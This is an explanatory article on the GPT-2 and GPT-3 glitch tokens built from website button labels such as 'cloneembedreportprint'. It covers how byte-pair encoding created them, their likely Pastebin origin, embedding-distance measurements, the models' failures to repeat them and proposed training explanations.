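# "cloneembedreportprint" and related glitch tokens made from website button text

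## How website button text became five GPT-2 tokens

"cloneembedreportprint" is an entry in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. It consists of four website button labels (clone, embed, report and print) with no spaces between them. Four more entries seem to come from the same row of buttons.

| Index | Token | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 30897 | reportprint | report + print |
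| 30898 | embedreportprint | embed + reportprint |
| 30899 | cloneembedreportprint | clone + embedreportprint |
| 30905 | rawdownload | raw + download |
| 30906 | rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint | rawdownload + cloneembedreportprint |

All five are "glitch tokens", strings that make a model behave abnormally. Typically, the model fails to repeat them when asked. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a research post from early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the five as one family, in which the longer strings contain the shorter ones.

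### Tokens, vocabulary and embeddings

A language model works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into pieces called tokens and replaces each token with a number, its index. The fixed list of all tokens is the vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. In the sample sentence in *bpe.py*, a commented rewrite of OpenAI's tokenizer code for GPT-2, "Hello" is one token, with index 15496, while the surname " Karpathy" is three tokens, " K", "arp" and "athy".

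GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The first 256 are single bytes, the basic units in which computers store text, so the tokenizer can represent any string. Another 50,000 are longer strings that OpenAI's program built from those bytes. The last marks the end of a document. OpenAI fixed this list before it trained GPT-2 and used it again for GPT-3.

Each index points to a row in a large table inside the model. The row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token on input. In the smallest GPT-2, each row has 768 numbers, according to the default settings published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The whole table has about 38.6 million numbers. Every token gets a row, but training has few chances to improve the rows of tokens that rarely appear in text.

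### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

The method that produced the 50,000 longer strings is byte-pair encoding, or BPE. It needs a large body of text and repeats one simple procedure:

1. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the text.
2. Take the most frequent pair and join it into a single new token wherever it occurs.
3. Add the new token to the vocabulary under the next free index.
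4. Count again, with the new token in place.

Each round is one merge. The first merge produced token 256, the second token 257, and so on, so merged tokens are numbered in the order they were created. "reportprint", token 30897, came from the 30,642nd merge.

BPE never removes tokens from its vocabulary, so a token that was useful only briefly, as a step toward a longer one, keeps its index permanently. These are called intermediate tokens, and the website button text shows how they arise.

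In an invented example, the full run of six labels occurs 1,000 times in the text, always complete, and no two of the labels appear side by side anywhere else. Earlier merges have already made each of the six words a single token, as usually happens with common words. Each run is then six tokens long and contains five neighbouring pairs, each with a count of 1,000. Because the five pairs tie, the program has to choose one to merge first. The table below follows the order of the real indices.

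| Merge | The run before the merge | New token | Copies left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | raw · download · clone · embed · report · print | reportprint | 0 |
| 2 | raw · download · clone · embed · reportprint | embedreportprint | 0 |
| 3 | raw · download · clone · embedreportprint | cloneembedreportprint | 0 |
| 4 | raw · download · cloneembedreportprint | rawdownload | 0 |
| 5 | rawdownload · cloneembedreportprint | rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint | 1,000 |

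After the first merge, the text contains 1,000 copies of "reportprint". The second merge uses up all of them, because each has "embed" in front of it. The third uses up every "embedreportprint" in the same way, and after the fifth the text contains 1,000 copies of the longest token and none of the other four. Breaking the ties differently would have produced different intermediate tokens, such as "downloadclone", but the same number of them. Joining six pieces into one takes five merges in any order, and each merge adds a token to the vocabulary, so the six buttons produced five tokens.

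The tokenizer splits new text by starting from single bytes and applying the merges in the order BPE found them. A complete run of the labels therefore passes through all the intermediate stages and becomes token 30906. Token 30899 can appear only where the text has "cloneembedreportprint" without "rawdownload" directly before it.

So the four shorter tokens would have been scarce in GPT-2's training text even if that text had been identical to the text used to build the tokenizer. The longest token should have been as common in the training text as in the tokenizer's text, unless OpenAI removed the pages containing it before training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for tokens that appeared rarely or never in models' training data. Their examples include two of the four shorter tokens, "reportprint" for GPT-2 Medium and "embedreportprint" for GPT-2 XL.

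### What the indices show about the original text

The worked example assumes that the labels always occurred together. The real indices suggest that this was very nearly true.

BPE merges the most frequent pair at each step, so the counts of successive merges can only stay level or fall. Any pair left alone by a merge was no more frequent than the merged pair, and any pair that includes the new token can occur no more often than the token itself. The count for merge 30,642 ("reportprint") is therefore at least as high as the count for merge 30,651 (the full run), and the counts for the eight merges between them fall within that range.

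The interval is probably tiny because it spans only nine steps. If counts fall roughly in inverse proportion to rank, as word frequencies in ordinary text tend to do, they drop by about 0.03 percent over those steps. On that estimate, about 9,997 of every 10,000 times that "report" and "print" stood together in the tokenizer's text were part of a complete run of all six labels. The assumption about rank is crude, and a steeper curve would make the drop larger, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

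The most famous glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", is a Reddit username, and one of its intermediates is "GoldMagikarp". Rumbelow and Watkins list them at 43453 and 42202, a distance of 1,251 merges. The same rough rule gives a drop in count of about 3 percent, a hundred times as large as for the button text. A likely reason is that the longer token starts with a space, so it can form only where a space precedes the name. Where a slash preceded it, as in "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", the text added to the count of "GoldMagikarp" but not to that of the longer token.

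The button tokens' IDs have a small gap, from 30900 to 30904. The five entries there come from other pairs whose counts fell in the same narrow range, since joining six labels takes only five merges and the table at the top accounts for all of them. The gap means that "raw" and "download" were merged slightly later than the other labels. A space before "raw" on a few pages would explain the delay, and so might the way OpenAI's program settled ties.

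### Where the labels came from

GPT-2's tokenizer first divides text into chunks, and merges happen only inside a chunk. The rule in *bpe.py* separates letters, digits, punctuation and white space, except that a single space stays attached to whatever follows it. "Raw download clone" on an ordinary page would therefore become three chunks, which could not be merged however often the phrase appeared.

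The labels must therefore have reached the tokenizer as one unbroken string of letters, with no space, line break, vertical bar or bullet between them. They must also have been in lower case, because the tokenizer treats "Raw" and "raw" as different strings.

Programmers sometimes join words on purpose when they name parts of their code. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) classifies tokens made of joined common words as "word tokens", and its example from GPT-4, "ByPrimaryKey", is this kind of name. But nobody has a reason to type "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", and the button labels almost certainly did not appear as a single word on the original page.

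The likely culprit is the step that turns a web page into plain text. A page is written in HTML, in which tags mark out the links, buttons and paragraphs. Two neighbouring buttons might look like this in the source:

`<a>raw</a><a>download</a>`

The gap a reader sees between "raw" and "download" comes from the style sheet, which controls the page's layout. The page itself has no space character there, so a program that removes the tags and puts nothing in their place returns "rawdownload". If the program had replaced each tag with a space or a line break, it would have returned two words, and the five tokens would not exist.

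The best candidate for the site is Pastebin, where people share plain text by link, often computer code or log files. The six labels appear to match a row of controls on its older pages. "Raw" shows only the text of a post, "clone" starts a new post from a copy, and "embed" gives code for displaying the post on another website.

This explanation also fits what is known about OpenAI's data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, which came from pages that Reddit users had linked to in submissions with a score of at least 3, according to EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*, the documentation of a public dataset built on the same plan. Reddit users often link to Pastebin when a log or script is too long to post directly. A site that prints the same controls on every page would also make the counts almost perfectly regular.

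Identifying Pastebin as the source is an inference from the button labels. OpenAI never released WebText, so nobody outside the company can search it for the string and see which pages contained it. Another site with the same six controls in the same order would explain the tokens equally well.

### The leading space

Discussions of glitch tokens often quote "cloneembedreportprint" with a leading space, as " cloneembedreportprint", but the token in the vocabulary has none. Adding the space changes the model's input.

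Many GPT-2 tokens begin with a space because of the exception in the chunking rule. This space appears as Ġ in OpenAI's files. In the copy of the merge table that comes with *GPT-2模型*, a Chinese-language package for running GPT-2, the line for the username SolidGoldMagikarp is "ĠSolid GoldMagikarp", so the token starts with a space. Rumbelow and Watkins also list " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitrome" with the space, and "reportprint", "embedreportprint" and "rawdownload" without it.

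Under the merge rules, typing a space before the string produces two tokens, " clone" and "embedreportprint". The tokenizer receives the chunk "Ġcloneembedreportprint", where Ġ stands for the space. Words beginning with c are very common in English, so the merge that joins a space to a following c comes early in the list, long before any merge specific to this string. The c therefore joins the space first, and the front of the chunk grows into " clone". The rest merges as usual into "reportprint" and then "embedreportprint". The next merge requires "clone" without a space, but the chunk has only " clone", so merging stops.

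The same reasoning gives the likely result for the whole family:

| String | With nothing before it | With a space before it |
|---|---|---|
| reportprint | one token | " report" + "print" |
| embedreportprint | one token | " embed" + "reportprint" |
| cloneembedreportprint | one token | " clone" + "embedreportprint" |
| rawdownload | one token | " raw" + "download" |
| rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint | one token | " raw" + "download" + "cloneembedreportprint" |

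For two of the strings, a stray space removes the glitch tokens and leaves ordinary words. For the other three, it replaces one glitch token with a shorter one. An experimenter who asks a model about " cloneembedreportprint" is testing token 30898 but could easily attribute the result to 30899.

The right-hand column shows that the longest token does not begin with Ġ, so the row of buttons normally came after a line break, a digit or a punctuation mark, or at the very start of the text. If the labels had usually followed a space on the original pages, BPE would have joined " raw" to "download", and the longest token would begin with Ġ.

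Putting a string in quotation marks usually leaves its token intact, because the tokenizer treats the marks as punctuation and starts a new chunk after them. The exception is "reportprint" when it directly follows a single quotation mark at the start of a line. The chunking rule checks first for common English contractions, including the 're in "they're", so it splits off the quotation mark and the letters "re", leaving "portprint". Rumbelow and Watkins used this layout in one of their tests, which gave the model three worked examples of repetition and then the test string in single quotation marks on a new line. Under GPT-2's rules, a test of "reportprint" in that format would not have contained token 30897. Their direct requests ("Please repeat back the string…") avoid the problem because a space comes before the quotation mark and the tokenizer groups the two together.

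## How the tokens were found and catalogued in early 2023

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the button-text tokens by accident in January 2023, while working on a way to generate prompts at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes their method, which starts from a chosen output, such as a single word, and searches for the input that makes a model most likely to produce it.

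They reported the tokens in three posts on LessWrong, an online discussion forum. The first, on 5 February, described how they had found the tokens and included a list. In a follow-up the next day, they added measurements, gave the exact wording of their prompts and grouped the tokens into families. In the third, on 14 February, they looked into where the strings had come from.

Some people on Twitter already knew about one of the tokens, " SolidGoldMagikarp". In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a thread from around 2 February, users compared what different models produced when asked to repeat it. The posts added a way of finding such tokens and a long list of them, including those made from website button text.

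### Clusters with strange centres

Searches like theirs usually use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes whatever small change to the input would most improve the result. A token can't be changed slightly, because nothing lies between token 30897 and token 30898. The method therefore adjusted embeddings, which are lists of ordinary numbers, and kept pulling them back toward the embeddings of real tokens. This is only practical if tokens with similar embeddings tend to have related meanings.

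Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens by sorting token embeddings with k-means, a standard method for dividing points into a chosen number of groups, k. The method starts with k trial centres, often placed at random. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average position of its group, called the centroid. It repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The centroid seldom coincides with any actual token.

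Many of the clusters made sense, and similar ones formed from different random starts. To see what each cluster was about, the two researchers looked up the token nearest to its centroid, which should have been a typical member. Instead, the same few odd strings kept appearing across clusters. Some were invisible control characters, and others were long strings such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint".

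The odd tokens rarely belonged to the clusters whose centres they were nearest to. Most were in a few clusters of their own.

### From the origin to the centroid

Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed that the odd tokens were the ones nearest to the origin, the point where every number in the embedding is zero. When that proved wrong, they tried the centroid of all 50,257 embeddings, which they compare to the centre of mass of a cloud. Many of the odd tokens were among the closest to it. The two guesses would have been equivalent if the centroid were at the origin, so the result also implies that the embeddings aren't centred there.

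Geometry explains why a token near the overall centroid would keep turning up at the centres of unrelated clusters. In GPT2-small, the smallest version of GPT-2, the average token is 3.39 units from the overall centroid and the closest tokens are about 1.53 units from it. If a cluster's centre is 1.5 units from the overall centroid, then by Pythagoras a typical member is about √(3.39² − 1.5²) = 3.0 units from the cluster's centre.

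An odd token whose direction is unrelated to the cluster is about √(1.53² + 1.5²) = 2.1 units from the cluster's centre, because two unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. The token is therefore nearer to the centre than most of the cluster's own members, even though it has no connection with their meaning.

K-means assigns each token to only one cluster, even if that token is the nearest to dozens of cluster centres. A token near the middle of the cloud is usually closest to a centre that also lies near the middle, so most of the odd tokens land in the same few clusters.

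The tokens also turned up when Rumbelow and Watkins listed the nearest neighbours of almost any token. A commenter on the second post identified this as hubness, a known effect in which a few points become near neighbours of a disproportionate share of the others as the number of dimensions grows.

### Distances in three models

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, so the researchers could not measure distances in that model, which later produced their strangest results. They instead used three models with public embeddings: GPT2-small, GPT2-xl (the largest GPT-2) and GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI that uses the same tokens. They left out the 143 dummy entries that pad GPT-J's embedding table to a convenient size.

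The distance is the ordinary straight-line one. For a token with embedding *e* and a centroid *c*, each a list of *n* numbers, it is

√((e₁ − c₁)² + (e₂ − c₂)² + … + (eₙ − cₙ)²)

The models use different scales, so a distance is meaningful only relative to others in the same model. The table gives the published figures for the button-text tokens in GPT-J and GPT2-xl.

| Token | GPT-J: distance | GPT-J: rank, closest first | GPT2-xl: distance | GPT2-xl: rank, farthest first |
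|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedreportprint | 0.063 | 9 | 3.329 | 5 |
| cloneembedreportprint | 0.075 | 32 | – | not in first 20 |
| rawdownload | 0.075 | 33 | 3.340 | 1 |
| rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint | 0.106 | 42 | – | not in first 20 |
| reportprint | 0.145 | 50 | 3.323 | 16 |
| *Mean of all tokens* | *1.003* | | *1.838* | |

In GPT-J, all five tokens are among the 50 closest to the centroid, out of more than 50,000. "embedreportprint" is at 6 percent of the average distance, and "reportprint", the farthest of the five, is at 14 percent. Distance does not follow string length. Of the four tokens that end in "reportprint", the shortest is the farthest from the centroid and the second shortest is the closest.

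GPT2-xl has the reverse pattern. The tokens closest to its centroid are among the most common in English, such as " It", " That", "'re" and the full stop, while the odd tokens are among the farthest from it. "rawdownload" is the farthest, at 1.8 times the average distance. Its rank means little by itself, because the 20 farthest tokens all lie between 3.321 and 3.340, a spread of about half a percent. Most of the others in this group are single bytes, mainly control characters.

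The evidence for the centroid hypothesis is weaker in GPT2-small than in GPT-J, though the hypothesis is usually said to hold there too. The closest tokens in GPT2-small are at 45 percent of the average distance from the centroid, compared with 6 percent in GPT-J. None of the button-text tokens is among the 21 closest listed in the second post, so it gives no figures for this family. Its list of the 20 farthest tokens includes four that the researchers classed as glitch tokens: "soDeliveryDate", "inventoryQuantity", "natureconservancy" and "isSpecialOrderable", all apparently from web pages.

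The odd tokens were at the centre in one model and at the edge in another, and in GPT2-small some were in each place. An unusual distance from the centre was therefore a good reason to suspect a token, but it could not define the category.

### Testing every token

At first the tokens only looked strange. The researchers searched the web for some of the strings, found nothing substantial, and then asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about them. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a different word and could not repeat most of the other odd strings either. Failure to repeat a simple string was their original criterion for what they called "weird" or "forbidden" tokens.

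ChatGPT was a poor instrument for experiments. It had no temperature setting, and OpenAI was changing it from day to day. For most of the work they used davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, which they could run at temperature 0 and reach through a programming interface. That made it possible to test the whole vocabulary, which they did in two stages:

1. They put each of the 50,257 tokens into a request to repeat it and sent the requests to davinci-instruct-beta. A program compared the answers with the tokens, ignoring capitals and quotation marks. The model had repeated the vast majority without trouble, which left a few thousand suspects.
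2. They grouped the suspects into lists of 50 and asked ChatGPT to repeat each list as accurately as possible. Comparing its answers with the lists left 374 tokens, about 0.7 percent of the vocabulary.

They sorted these 374 into about 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused tokens are mostly fragments of familiar words that seldom stand alone. ChatGPT returned "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". It could easily produce the letters as part of the word but strongly tended not to produce them alone.

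A token counted as weird if it made ChatGPT stall or give an unrelated answer, or made davinci-instruct-beta produce something insulting, sinister or bizarre. All five button-text tokens are on the weird list.

The sweep could miss glitch tokens, because the researchers tested a token on ChatGPT only if davinci-instruct-beta had failed to repeat it in the first stage. They also found that the same prompt could produce different answers for many glitch tokens, even at temperature 0, so a single chance success could have excluded a token that usually failed. The second stage is hard to reproduce because OpenAI appears to have changed how ChatGPT handles the tokens by 14 February, nine days after the first post.

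The researchers tested each of the 133 tokens on the weird list with twelve versions of the request, which varied the wording and the type of quotation mark. This made 1,596 combinations, many of which they ran several times, for many thousands of answers in all.

### A loose category

Rumbelow and Watkins acknowledge that the category is loose. They describe "different degrees of anomalousness" and offer their list as a starting point for further work. In the second post, they call their search "somewhat ad hoc" and their working definition "somewhat fuzzy".

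The first set had 73 tokens. A later test of repetition used 85. The first published list had 133, and additions brought it to 141. Two strings, " Leilan" and "aterasu", are on both the list of weird tokens and the list of merely confused ones.

Some entries on the weird list are short runs of punctuation or single Japanese characters, which have little in common with Reddit usernames or button text. Any count of the glitch tokens in GPT-3 therefore depends on which models someone tests, how they phrase the request and what they count as a glitch. The button-text tokens are a clearer case than most because they stand out in GPT-J's embeddings and also failed a test of behaviour in other models.

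### The nested families

Many of the strings on the list contain one another. The second post sorts them into 14 families and writes each family as a single string, with square brackets around every part that is a listed token in its own right. The button text becomes:

`[rawdownload][clone[embed[reportprint]]]`

The brackets, read from the inside out, follow the merges that built the strings, and the whole line is the fifth token. "clone" and "embed" don't have their own brackets because the researchers had no trouble with those words.

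This family is the largest of the 14, with five members. It is also the only one in which two listed tokens, joined end to end, form a third. In the others, the longest string is a shorter listed token with ordinary text added, as in `Solid[GoldMagikarp]` and `[quickShip]Available`.

Grouping the tokens this way made them easier to trace, because one source could account for a whole family. The first post had already suggested online shops, Reddit threads and game log files as likely origins, and the third post followed up on the individual names.

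Tokens in the same family did not always behave the same way. "oreAnd" is only on the "merely confused" list, while the three longer strings built from it, including "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", are on the "weird" list. Similarly, "ActionCode" is on the "merely confused" list and "externalActionCode" is on the "weird" list. The button-text tokens are all on the "weird" list, including the shortest, "reportprint" and "rawdownload".

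## What models did when asked to repeat them

Rumbelow and Watkins gave davinci-instruct-beta twelve versions of the request "Please can you repeat back the string '…' to me?", with the token in place of the dots. They used six wordings, which differed in details such as "could" for "can" or "please" at the end, and tried each with both single and double quotation marks.

The temperature was 0, so each request should have had one fixed answer. According to Rumbelow and Watkins, a change as small as swapping single quotation marks for double ones often produced an entirely different answer.

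### Answers to the button text

Four of the published answers clearly belong to this family: "clone this", "clone my clone", "embedEMOTE" and " embed newcomment ". The second post lists them without the requests that produced them. Judging by their first words, the "clone" answers probably came from "cloneembedreportprint" and the "embed" answers from "embedreportprint". Each answer starts with the first label and continues with something unrelated.

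All twelve requests to repeat the longest token, "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", produced a shortened copy of the string. Rumbelow and Watkins saw this consistency with only one other token, " Dragonbound", which always produced "Deity".

The "newcomment" in one of the answers probably has little to do with the button text, although it looks like another website button. The fragment " newcom" is an ordinary token that the models could easily repeat, and the researchers estimate that it appeared in about 15 percent of all the answers they collected. These included answers about tokens from quite different sources, such as " guiActiveUn", which comes from a space-flight game. The researchers found no sign of this pattern in GPT-2 or GPT-J.

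ChatGPT gave the clearest result for a single token. When a commenter on the second post put 'rawdownload' in quotation marks and asked ChatGPT to repeat the string, it answered "LL". Without the quotation marks, it repeated the string correctly. Someone replied that the leading space caused the difference, because only the quoted version contained the glitch token.

The commenter passed on another explanation, that quotation marks separate the string from its context and so make it harder to copy. According to the reply, this might contribute, but the tokenization explanation held up across large numbers of prompts.

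### Truncation and the leading space

ChatGPT sometimes shortened the longer strings too. Rumbelow and Watkins explain that it writes the string until it reaches a shorter token that it can't produce. If so, an attempt at "cloneembedreportprint" would stop after "clone", because "embedreportprint" is one of those tokens.

The problem with this explanation is that the model receives the whole string as the single number 30899, which doesn't show that the string begins with "clone". The explanation makes more sense if the request had a space before the string. The model would then have read an ordinary " clone" followed by "embedreportprint", and could have copied the first and failed on the second.

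That is an inference, since the "clone" answers appear without their requests. But the researchers' examples from other families fit it well. Some have a leading space that the vocabulary entry lacks:

| String as written in the example | Likely tokens | Answers from davinci-instruct-beta |
|---|---|---|
| " TPPStreamerBot" | " TPP" + "StreamerBot" | "TPP practition", "TPP voluntee" |
| " InstoreAndOnline" | " Inst" + "oreAndOnline" | "Institute", "Instruction", "Inst unintention" |
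| "StreamerBot" | one token | "You're a jerk." |
| "oreAndOnline" | one token | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D", "You are a newcommer." |

When the extra space is present, the answers begin with the ordinary piece that the space would have split off, while the other answers have nothing recognisable in common with the string. The strings in the first two rows were also in quotation marks, at least in the requests printed in full, so the marks alone did not prevent copying.

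The first post also shows the longest button-text token with a leading space when it reports the twelve shortened copies. If the requests included that space, the model received two ordinary tokens followed by a glitch token, which would explain why it shortened the string so reliably.

The pattern has exceptions. " Skydragon" is a single token, including its space, and one of the answers to it was "Dragons". A model can therefore pick up something about a string from a glitch token alone, and "clone this" could have arisen that way.

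### Insults, evasions and other answers

The button text produced tame results compared with many of the other tokens. When asked to repeat a token, davinci-instruct-beta often evaded the request with answers such as "I can't hear you." Sometimes it substituted another word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline". It also named other glitch tokens, giving "SpaceEngineers" for "EStreamFrame", and it responded to one single-byte token with "You're a nerd."

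ChatGPT more often stalled after the opening quotation mark. A commenter suggested that it had produced the token that marks the end of a document instead of the string, which would end the answer there.

Some readers looked for a hidden meaning in the stranger answers. One commenter gave a list of glitch tokens to text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 model. The commenter described the tokens as a coded language and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor described itself. The model's sentence began "I am a powerful being, capable of rawdownloadEStreaming" and later used "cloneStore" and "embedEngineDebug".

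The commenter then ran the same request without the glitch tokens, and the model still answered in the voice of a "sentient being" striving to fulfil its purpose. The grand tone came from the request, and the tokens had supplied only some of the vocabulary.

### Different answers at temperature 0

When answers varied at temperature 0, they could be unrelated in meaning. For " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta produced "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often.

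Rumbelow and Watkins guess that floating-point error makes the responses vary. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When a large model runs on many processors at once, that order can vary. This normally doesn't affect the output, because the top-scored token is well ahead of the next. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. The researchers suggest that glitch tokens leave the model so uncertain that near-ties become common.

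Requests were rarely run more than 15 times. An answer that came up one time in ten would be missing from all 15 runs about a fifth of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21), so some tokens that looked stable may not have been.

### Repetition by example in GPT-2 and GPT-J

The twelve requests were a poor test for GPT-2 and GPT-J, which had no training in following instructions. When asked directly, the two models almost never repeated a glitch token and often produced an apology instead. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore switched to the three-shot prompt, which contained three worked examples. The examples were "Turntable", " expectation" with a leading space, and "215", each followed by an exact copy of itself.

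They ran this on 85 glitch tokens and, for comparison, on 100 random English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits.

| Model | Glitch tokens repeated (of 85) | Words repeated (of 100) | Nonsense strings repeated (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 (21%) | 82 | 89 |
| GPT2-xl | 43 (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 (20%) | 100 | 100 |

GPT-J copied all 100 nonsense strings, so unfamiliarity alone did not prevent copying. The tokenizer splits such strings into short, common tokens, which the model can copy one by one.

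GPT-J is much larger than GPT2-xl but repeated fewer than half as many glitch tokens. The tokens lie close to the centroid in GPT-J but not in GPT2-xl, and the researchers suggested that this closeness might interfere with repetition.

The post gives only totals for this test, not results for the button-text tokens. At the overall rates, GPT2-xl would have repeated two or three of the five tokens, and GPT-J and GPT2-small would have repeated one each. The researchers published fuller records for their first 73 tokens, but those come from a different test, the twelve requests to davinci-instruct-beta.

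### Matching models by their mistakes

In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, a post from 9 February 2023, a researcher known as janus used patterns in the wrong answers to work out which models were related. OpenAI made its "instruct" models by further training base models, which had learned only to continue text. An instruct model might have kept its base model's odd reaction to a glitch token.

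janus asked each instruct model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", found a token that the model strongly favoured in its answer, and checked the probability each base model assigned to the same token. Some prompts also included the opening words of the answer.

| Instruct model | Favoured token | Highest base model | Second-highest base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" (24%) | ada (0.30%) | davinci (0.20%) |
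| text-babbage-001 | "An" (65%) | babbage (0.46%) | code-davinci-002 (0.19%) |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" (12%) | curie (2.8%) | code-davinci-002 (0.007%) |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" (99.99%) | code-davinci-002 (32%) | davinci (0.04%) |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" (99.8%) | code-davinci-002 (33%) | ada (0.06%) |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc" (67%) | babbage (0.02%) | code-davinci-002 (0.007%) |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e" (23%) | babbage (0.07%) | davinci (0.06%) |

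The match for text-curie-001 is strong, because curie gave "Go" nearly 400 times the probability that any other base model did. The two matches with code-davinci-002 are even stronger, and they serve as a check on the method because the parentage of those two models was already known. The evidence for ada and babbage is much weaker, since their probabilities were about 1.5 and 2.5 times the runner-up's. Janus found no match for the last two models in the table.

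One of those two is davinci-instruct-beta, which produced "clone my clone", so the method can't trace that answer back to a base model. The post shows figures only for " SolidGoldMagikarp", though janus reports similar results for other tokens near the centroid.

The same figures only partly support the floating-point guess. In code-davinci-002, "dis" and "dist" had almost equal probabilities, 32.0 and 32.7 percent, so rounding could change which one ranked higher. But text-davinci-002 gave "dis" nearly all the probability, so a glitch token does not always produce a near-tie.

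### The ChatGPT patch and what still works

ChatGPT's reactions changed over several weeks before they disappeared. When asked for " Smartstocks", it first answered "Followers", a couple of weeks later "406", and by early February it stalled. On 14 February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that ChatGPT could now repeat the tokens, and concluded that OpenAI had patched it overnight. *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, their post from the same day, distinguishes ChatGPT's behavior before and after that date. Before it, a request for a poem about " petertodd" often produced a poem about ChatGPT itself.

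The GPT-3 models that developers could access directly kept malfunctioning. A switch to a model with a different vocabulary would explain the sudden change in ChatGPT, because the new model would not have received the old tokens, but this is a guess.

OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models around the start of 2024. LessWrong's index *Glitch Tokens* lists a post by Watkins from 22 January 2024 subtitled "The final days of open GPT-3 research". Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the twelve requests on davinci-instruct-beta, so the published answers are the main evidence of how that model handled the button text.

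Anyone can download GPT-2 and GPT-J, however, so it would be easy to repeat the three-shot test on them for each of the five tokens, preferably with double quotation marks to keep "reportprint" intact. In July 2026, Thomas (2026) was still comparing home-trained models with OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*

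## Why the tokens misfire: the explanations and their tests

In their first post, Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI built the tokenizer from raw scraped web text and then trained its models on more carefully curated text. A string could appear often enough in the scraped text to become a token but be almost absent from the training data.

They offered this explanation tentatively, and it is still the usual one. It only partly explains the button-text tokens, because a token can go unseen even when the two texts are identical.

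### Removed text and absorbed tokens

One possible explanation is that OpenAI removed the button text before training, by dropping the pages that contained it or by stripping out their menus. Either step would have removed all five tokens from the training data at once.

The other way is absorption, in which the text stays but the tokenizer merges the four shorter tokens into the longest one, which no other token absorbs.

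The longest token is therefore the test case. If GPT-2 handles it normally, absorption is enough to explain the family in that model. If GPT-2 fails on it too, some of the text was probably missing.

A basic objection to the removal story for GPT-2 is that nobody has shown that OpenAI used a separate text for the tokenizer, and OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 doesn't mention one. A tokenizer is meant to compress the text that the model will read, so the natural order is to finish the dataset first and build the tokenizer from it. The website debris in the vocabulary suggests that the finished dataset contained such debris.

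The objection is much weaker for GPT-3. OpenAI trained it on a larger and different mix of text but reused the GPT-2 vocabulary, so a string could become rare without anyone deliberately removing it.

### What training does to an unseen token

Neel Nanda, who studies how language models work internally, gave a more mechanical explanation in a comment on Rumbelow and Watkins's first post. It depends on the difference between a token's embedding and its unembedding, the numbers the model uses to score the token as a possible next output.

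Training does not adjust the embedding of a token that never occurs in the training text. The model looks up an embedding only when its token occurs, so the unseen token's embedding affects no predictions, and no prediction error can be used to correct it.

The unembedding gets a great deal of training, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at every step. If *u* is the token's unembedding and *h* is the model's internal state just before it predicts, the score is

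u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ

The model converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest form of training, it then adjusts each unembedding by

−η(p − y)h

where η is a small step size, p is the probability the model gave the token, and y is 1 if the token was the right answer and 0 if it wasn't. For an unseen token y is always 0, so every adjustment is a small push away from the current *h*. At the start p is only about 1 in 50,257, which makes each push tiny, but training involves billions of them. They fade as the token's probability falls.

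Training pushes the unembeddings of all unseen tokens in nearly the same way, so they drift in the same direction. Land and Bartolo also describe this drift and suggest that the shared direction lets a model reliably give very low scores to tokens that are never correct.

On Nanda's account, the model fails to repeat a token because it receives the token as numbers it never learned to interpret, and because it has learned that the token practically never comes next. The parts of the network that copy earlier text don't help, because training never required them to copy this token.

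GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, an arrangement called tied embeddings. Training updates meant for a token's output row therefore also change the row used for input. GPT-J has two separate tables. Nanda said that GPT-3 does too, and thought that the clustering results reflected how GPT-2 was trained.

He also found that 99 vocabulary entries, about 0.2 percent of the total, never occur in OpenWebText, the public recreation of GPT-2's training text. The list of "truly weird" tokens had 133 entries, so at least 34 of them do occur in OpenWebText. Evidently, a token can misfire in GPT-3 even if it appears in text of this kind.

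### Why the distances point in opposite directions

Nanda's account explains why the tokens lie near the centre of the embeddings in GPT-J but at the edge in GPT2-xl. In GPT-J, unseen tokens' rows in the input table get no gradient updates. Many training setups use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step, so these rows shrink toward zero. Without it, they keep their starting values, which are usually small. Ordinary tokens move outward in all directions as the model learns their meanings, which leaves the unseen ones near the centre.

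GPT2-xl uses the same embedding matrix for input and output, so training updates from the output side also change the input embeddings. These updates move the embeddings of all tokens unseen in training in the same direction, leaving them outside the main cluster of embeddings.

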